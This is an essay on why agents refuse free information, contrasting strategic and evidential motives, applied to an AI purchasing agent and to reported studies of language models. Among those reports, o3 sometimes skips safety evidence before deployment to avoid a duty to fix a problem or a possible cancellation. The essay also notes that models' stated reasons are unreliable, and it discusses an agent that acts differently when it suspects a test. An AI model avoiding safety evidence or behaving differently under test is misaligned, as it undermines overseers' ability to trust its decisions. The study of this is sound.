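| Why the agent refuses | Looking is secret | Others' moves are fixed | A coin decides who looks | Later act is bound in advance | Sealed device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others would react | Looks | Looks | Hopes not to see | Looks | Uses it only if others can see and trust its rule |
| Looking is a bad sign | Refuses | Refuses | Doesn't mind seeing | Refuses | Uses it |
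| The later act is a bad sign | Refuses | Refuses | Hopes not to see, if the predictor foresees the coin | Looks | Sets it to one act whatever the facts |
| Dread or spoiled enjoyment | Refuses | Refuses | Hopes not to see | Refuses | Uses it |
| Weak self-control | Refuses | Refuses | Hopes not to see | Looks | Uses it |
| Excuse for selfishness | Looks if only others' opinions matter | Refuses | Hopes not to see | Usually looks | Declines it, or sets it to act selfishly |
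| Risk attitude, imprecise probabilities or inexact observation | Refuses | Refuses | Hopes not to see | Looks | Uses it |
| Instructions or confidentiality | Refuses | Refuses | Depends on the rule | Refuses | Depends on the rule |

Some evidence supports the excuse row. The British Psychological Society's summary of the meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues mentions two studies that offered people the information only after they had shown how altruistic they were. These participants could no longer pretend that they would have been generous if they had known, and 80 per cent were willing to look.

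The evidence on whether secrecy stops people from refusing information is mixed. In the Cologne bargaining experiment, few proposers refused information when the responder couldn't find out. But Grossman and Hua report that people still avoid information in double-blind experiments, where nobody can connect them with their choices. Grossman and van der Weele, in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, model someone who avoids the facts to keep a good opinion of herself, a reason that would also apply in private.

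### Fixing the others' moves

The second test distinguishes strategic from evidential refusal most clearly. Suppose that in the company's past deals, 90 per cent of suppliers had retooled when the agent left the file closed, and only 30 per cent when it opened the file. The suppliers had always decided before the platform offered the file, so opening it can't have influenced them, and nobody knows why retooling is correlated with the file staying closed.

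If the agent reasons evidentially, it expects 0.9 × $40, or $36, from leaving the file closed and 0.3 × $56, or $16.80, from opening it, so it refuses. If it reasons causally, its probability *p* that this supplier has retooled is the same whether or not it looks. It expects $40*p* with the file closed and $56*p* with it open, so it looks unless it is sure he hasn't retooled, in which case it is indifferent.

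An agent that refused only to keep the supplier willing to retool will now look, because the supplier has no decision left to influence. The evidential agent still has its reason to refuse, which never depended on what the supplier would do next. The test also covers the Hirshleifer effect, since people who have already exchanged binding promises to insure one another lose nothing when the news arrives.

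Letting the agent look in secret should in theory also separate the two motives, but secrecy is harder to arrange. An agent that keeps logs may doubt that its look will stay secret and so keep refusing for strategic reasons. That doubt doesn't matter if the supplier can no longer act on what he finds out. Secrecy also removes some people's need for an excuse, so a person who refuses in public but looks in private may have been worried about her reputation rather than her opponent's next move.

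The moves have to be completely fixed, however. If the company will buy from the same supplier next year, he may retool less readily because the agent opened the file now, so a refusal in a supposedly final deal could still be strategic. Every motive in the table except the first predicts refusal in this test, so a refusal shows only that the supplier's reaction isn't the whole reason, not that the agent reasons evidentially.

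### What the coin can detect

The coin helps to identify an agent like Carl, for whom choosing to look is itself the bad sign. In the company's past deals, the agent tended to open the file when the supplier hadn't retooled. A fair coin has no connection with what the supplier did last week, so if the platform shows the file because of the coin, that isn't a bad sign, and the agent should welcome the chance to save $16. People who dread the contents, or who expect a supplier to react, would still hope not to see them.

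The coin test doesn't work for Skyrms's peek, where Eva refuses to look into the opaque box because she would then take both boxes. The predictor has guessed which boxes she will take, not whether she will look. Suppose he can foresee how the coin will land as well as what she will choose, and is still right nine times in ten. If the coin lands so that she sees the contents, she will still take both boxes, and taking both is the bad sign. She therefore hopes not to see the contents, just as someone who simply dreads looking would.

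If the predictor can't foresee the coin toss, Eva may stop minding only because the test has destroyed the connection between her choice and the contents of the box. She will take both boxes if the toss lets her see the contents and one if it doesn't, so he can predict her choice correctly only half the time. Someone who saw only that she no longer minded might wrongly conclude that looking had been the bad sign, when the bad sign was taking both boxes.

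Fixing the agent's later choice in advance separates the two motives better. If Eva has to take only the opaque box, she will accept a dollar to look, while Carl will still refuse.

The purchasing agent could be in Eva's position too. Suppose the pattern in past deals depended on the agent's offers, so that suppliers usually retooled when it offered a flat $60 and usually didn't when it matched its offer to their costs. It would then refuse the file because it expected to use what it read. If it had already fixed its offer at $60, it would have no reason to mind reading the file.

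### Using a fact without learning it

The sealed device comes from Conditionality, a principle that Ahmed and Salow propose as a safer replacement for the advice to look before you leap. According to this principle, one should let one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever doing so is free, even if one never learns the answer.

For example, suppose someone can bet on heads or tails, and can also make her bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. She now has four options: heads whatever the weather, tails whatever the weather, heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or the reverse. The first two are her original options, so the longer list can't be worse than the shorter one. This argument assumes only that she ranks the options consistently, so it works for many people who don't maximise expected utility. She also needn't learn the fact her bet depends on. If it depended on what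 the coin is made of, a computer could detect the material and place the bet she had chosen for it.

Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if looking gives the complete answer to some question, and if choosing after hearing the answer has the same result as choosing the best plan beforehand. The unmarked clock violates the first condition, because a glance doesn't tell the person exactly what she has learned. The lottery violates the second. In both cases she may refuse to look and still be happy to use the computer. With the clock, the computer could buy the bet on odd only when the hand was on an odd number, and she would make 40 cents every time.

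The device can therefore show whether an agent objects to knowing a fact or to acting on it. A patient who dreads a diagnosis might let a machine dispense the right pill without a label. In the experiment with the $6 and $5 options, a device could choose the $5 only when taking the $6 would leave the stranger with $1. Someone who wanted to be fair but couldn't bear to look would use the device, while someone who wanted an excuse to keep the $6 would refuse it.

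Ahmed and Salow don't discuss games or Newcomb's problem, and we have to apply the principle with care there. If the supplier expects the agent to set the device to offer exactly his cost, he won't retool, just as if the agent had read the file. He objects to an offer that depends on his cost, whether the agent or a program reads the file.

But if he can inspect the device's rule, and the agent can't change it, the device can do better than ignorance. Suppose it offers $50 when his cost is $20, and $60 when his cost is $60. Retooling then earns him $30 four times in ten, or $12 on average, which covers the $10 he spends. The company gains $44 on average instead of $40. A strategic agent that had kept the file closed should therefore welcome such a device. Eva would set hers to take only the opaque box whatever was inside it, which is no better than choosing without looking.

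### How language models behave

AI agents already bargain for people. In December 2025, about 70 people let agents built on Anthropic's Claude buy and sell for them, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, *Who Should Know What?*, 2026).

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested whether GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would choose to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned nothing. In part of the study, Tafveez varied the cost of inspecting and its consequences separately.

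| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty to act on a problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Free, with a duty and possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Free, with a duty but no threat of cancellation | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |

All four models looked every time when the evidence was free and created no duty. Most of their refusals had an ordinary explanation, since looking lost them points. For o3, much of the remaining effect came from the threat that looking could get the project cancelled. This is a causal reason to refuse, because looking could provoke the harmful reaction. When the threat was removed, which has much the same effect as holding the other agents' moves fixed, o3 went back to looking most of the time.

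In a separate set of cases where o3 had skipped the evidence, it looked at the evidence in 64 per cent of them once the duty to fix a problem was removed. The duty therefore influenced o3's choice in some cases, which is closer to avoiding an obligation. The same change affected none of GPT-5.5's cases and 8 per cent of Sonnet's. In the main benchmark, a model classified the reasons given for refusing and labelled none of them strategic ignorance.

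But an agent's stated reasons aren't a reliable guide. The models nearly always explained themselves in terms of expected value. They often mentioned the probability of a problem, yet raising it from 10 to 70 per cent changed how often they looked by at most 21 percentage points. The way Tafveez presented the evidence could also change a close decision without the model mentioning the presentation. This is a good reason to vary the situation, as the five tests do, as well as asking the agent why it refused.

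In negotiation experiments, researchers have mostly decided what each model knows. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of models bargained over groceries such as rice and tuna. When both sides knew each other's limits, buyers received 50 to 56 per cent of the available gain, depending on the model. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers received 58 to 70 per cent. Sellers also did better when they were the uninformed side. The researchers suggest that the uninformed side began with ambitious offers and the informed side gave way.

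This looks like Schelling's advantage, but nobody chose to be ignorant, so it can't show that a model would refuse information to get a better deal. The paper's methods and results sections also describe the two one-sided conditions in opposite ways. If the methods section were right, the informed side would have gained instead.

Erdogan and colleagues gave both sides more information and found that its effect depended on the model. When two agents traded goods, each was told either exact values or only which goods the other valued more. Exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 per cent. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, full information lowered Claude Opus 5.5's gains from about 95 to 64 per cent, because agents asked for more and beneficial trades failed.

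A strategist would need to predict such a loss and refuse the information to avoid it. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, models often work out early and accurately what the other side wants, but don't consistently turn this into bargaining leverage. This makes strategic ignorance a less likely explanation for an unopened file, at least for the models in that study.

More evidence that some models reason evidentially comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). Nine models played a single-round version of the prisoner's dilemma, which the students in Jena played repeatedly. Each model was told how similar its partner was to itself, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku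 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and not at all at 100.

In their written reasoning, some models treated the similarity score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. This is evidential reasoning, since one player's choice doesn't affect the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a causal reasoner would. Some models also responded to scores that were random noise, so a model may change its behaviour because of a correlation that doesn't exist.

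Other tests give similar evidence but do not settle how a given model will act. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, found that 15 models supported the evidential choice in 84 per cent of Newcomb-like problems on average. A simple evidential reasoner would take one box in Newcomb's problem and refuse to smoke in the smoking problem, where a hidden condition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. But *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, which covers models from early 2026, reports that the models took one box and smoked.

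An agent can know what each theory recommends without following it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98 per cent of 407 questions on reasoning about predictors and copies. They score attitudes with a separate set of 130 questions.

None of these results shows a model refusing free information because looking at it would be evidence of a bad outcome. Kundu and colleagues' games contain no information to refuse. A direct test would offer the purchasing agent the file after the supplier had decided, first telling it about the pattern in past deals and then repeating the offer without mentioning the pattern. An evidential agent should refuse the file only when told about the pattern.

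### A counterpart who predicts

The tests are hardest to interpret when the other side doesn't see whether the agent looks but has predicted it. This could easily happen with AI agents, because a supplier may be able to run the same model. Suppose he tested a copy of the purchasing agent on practice deals last week, and retooled only if he concluded that it would leave the file closed. His predictions are right nine times in ten. He can't see what the agent does today, and his decision is final.

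Leaving the file closed on any one occasion has no causal justification, because the supplier has already retooled or not, and opening the file can only help. Yet agents that leave it closed earn their companies an average of $36 (0.9 × $40), while agents that open it earn an average of $5.60 (0.1 × $56).

Now suppose the company chooses the agent's policy before the supplier runs his practice deals. If the policy is to leave such files closed, the copy will leave them closed too, and the supplier will probably retool. The policy therefore helps to cause the retooling. A company that reasons causally should adopt it, because it raises the expected gain by $30.40. This is a slightly different form of commitment, in which the supplier predicts the agent's choice instead of seeing it.

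The policy has to stay in force until the deal. A causal agent that merely resolves to leave the file closed will want to open it once the supplier has decided, and if the supplier can predict this, he won't retool. The company could remove the agent's permission to read cost files, or train it to leave them alone, but it has to do so before the supplier tests the agent. If he has already tested the old version, changing the policy can't influence him, and adopting it has no more causal justification than leaving one file closed.

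The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who rejects causal decision theory, suggests in *Can you control the past?* that an attractive alternative may have to recommend following the policy one would have wanted to commit to from a position of less knowledge. On this view, the agent should leave the file closed even though nothing forces it to. Carlsmith acknowledges the objection that this can mean choosing a payoff one knows for certain is lower.

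That objection suggests a further test, in which the researcher truthfully tells the agent that the supplier has retooled and then offers it the file. An evidential agent should now open the file, because choosing to look can't be bad news about a decision it already knows, and the company will gain $56 on average instead of $40. An agent that follows the earlier policy will still leave the file closed and give up the extra $16. Fixing the supplier's move wasn't enough to distinguish the two agents, because both would have refused the file while they didn't know his decision.

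A second comparison uses the unexplained pattern in past deals. If the pattern doesn't come from anyone predicting the agent's policy, committing earlier couldn't have improved the odds. An agent that keeps policies only for their effects should then open the file, while an evidential agent should still refuse.

Even the single act could have a causal justification in one situation. A copy in the supplier's practice deals may not be able to tell that it is in one. If the purchasing agent thinks it may be that copy, and cares about the company's later deal, it could leave the file closed to persuade the supplier to retool. Suppose the supplier always follows the result of his test, and the agent in the real deal will leave the file closed. Leaving it closed then gains the company $40 if the agent is the copy, and costs the company $16 if the deal is real. A causal agent should leave the file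 closed if it thinks the chance that it is in the test is above 16/56, or about 29 per cent. To find out whether this is its reason, a researcher would have to convince it that the deal was real.

In practice, the company may write "do not open cost files" into the agent's instructions before the supplier runs his test. The agent then refuses because of the instruction, and will refuse in nearly every test in the table. The strategic reason is the company's, and one can find it only by asking why the company wrote the rule and whether it did so before the supplier made his prediction.
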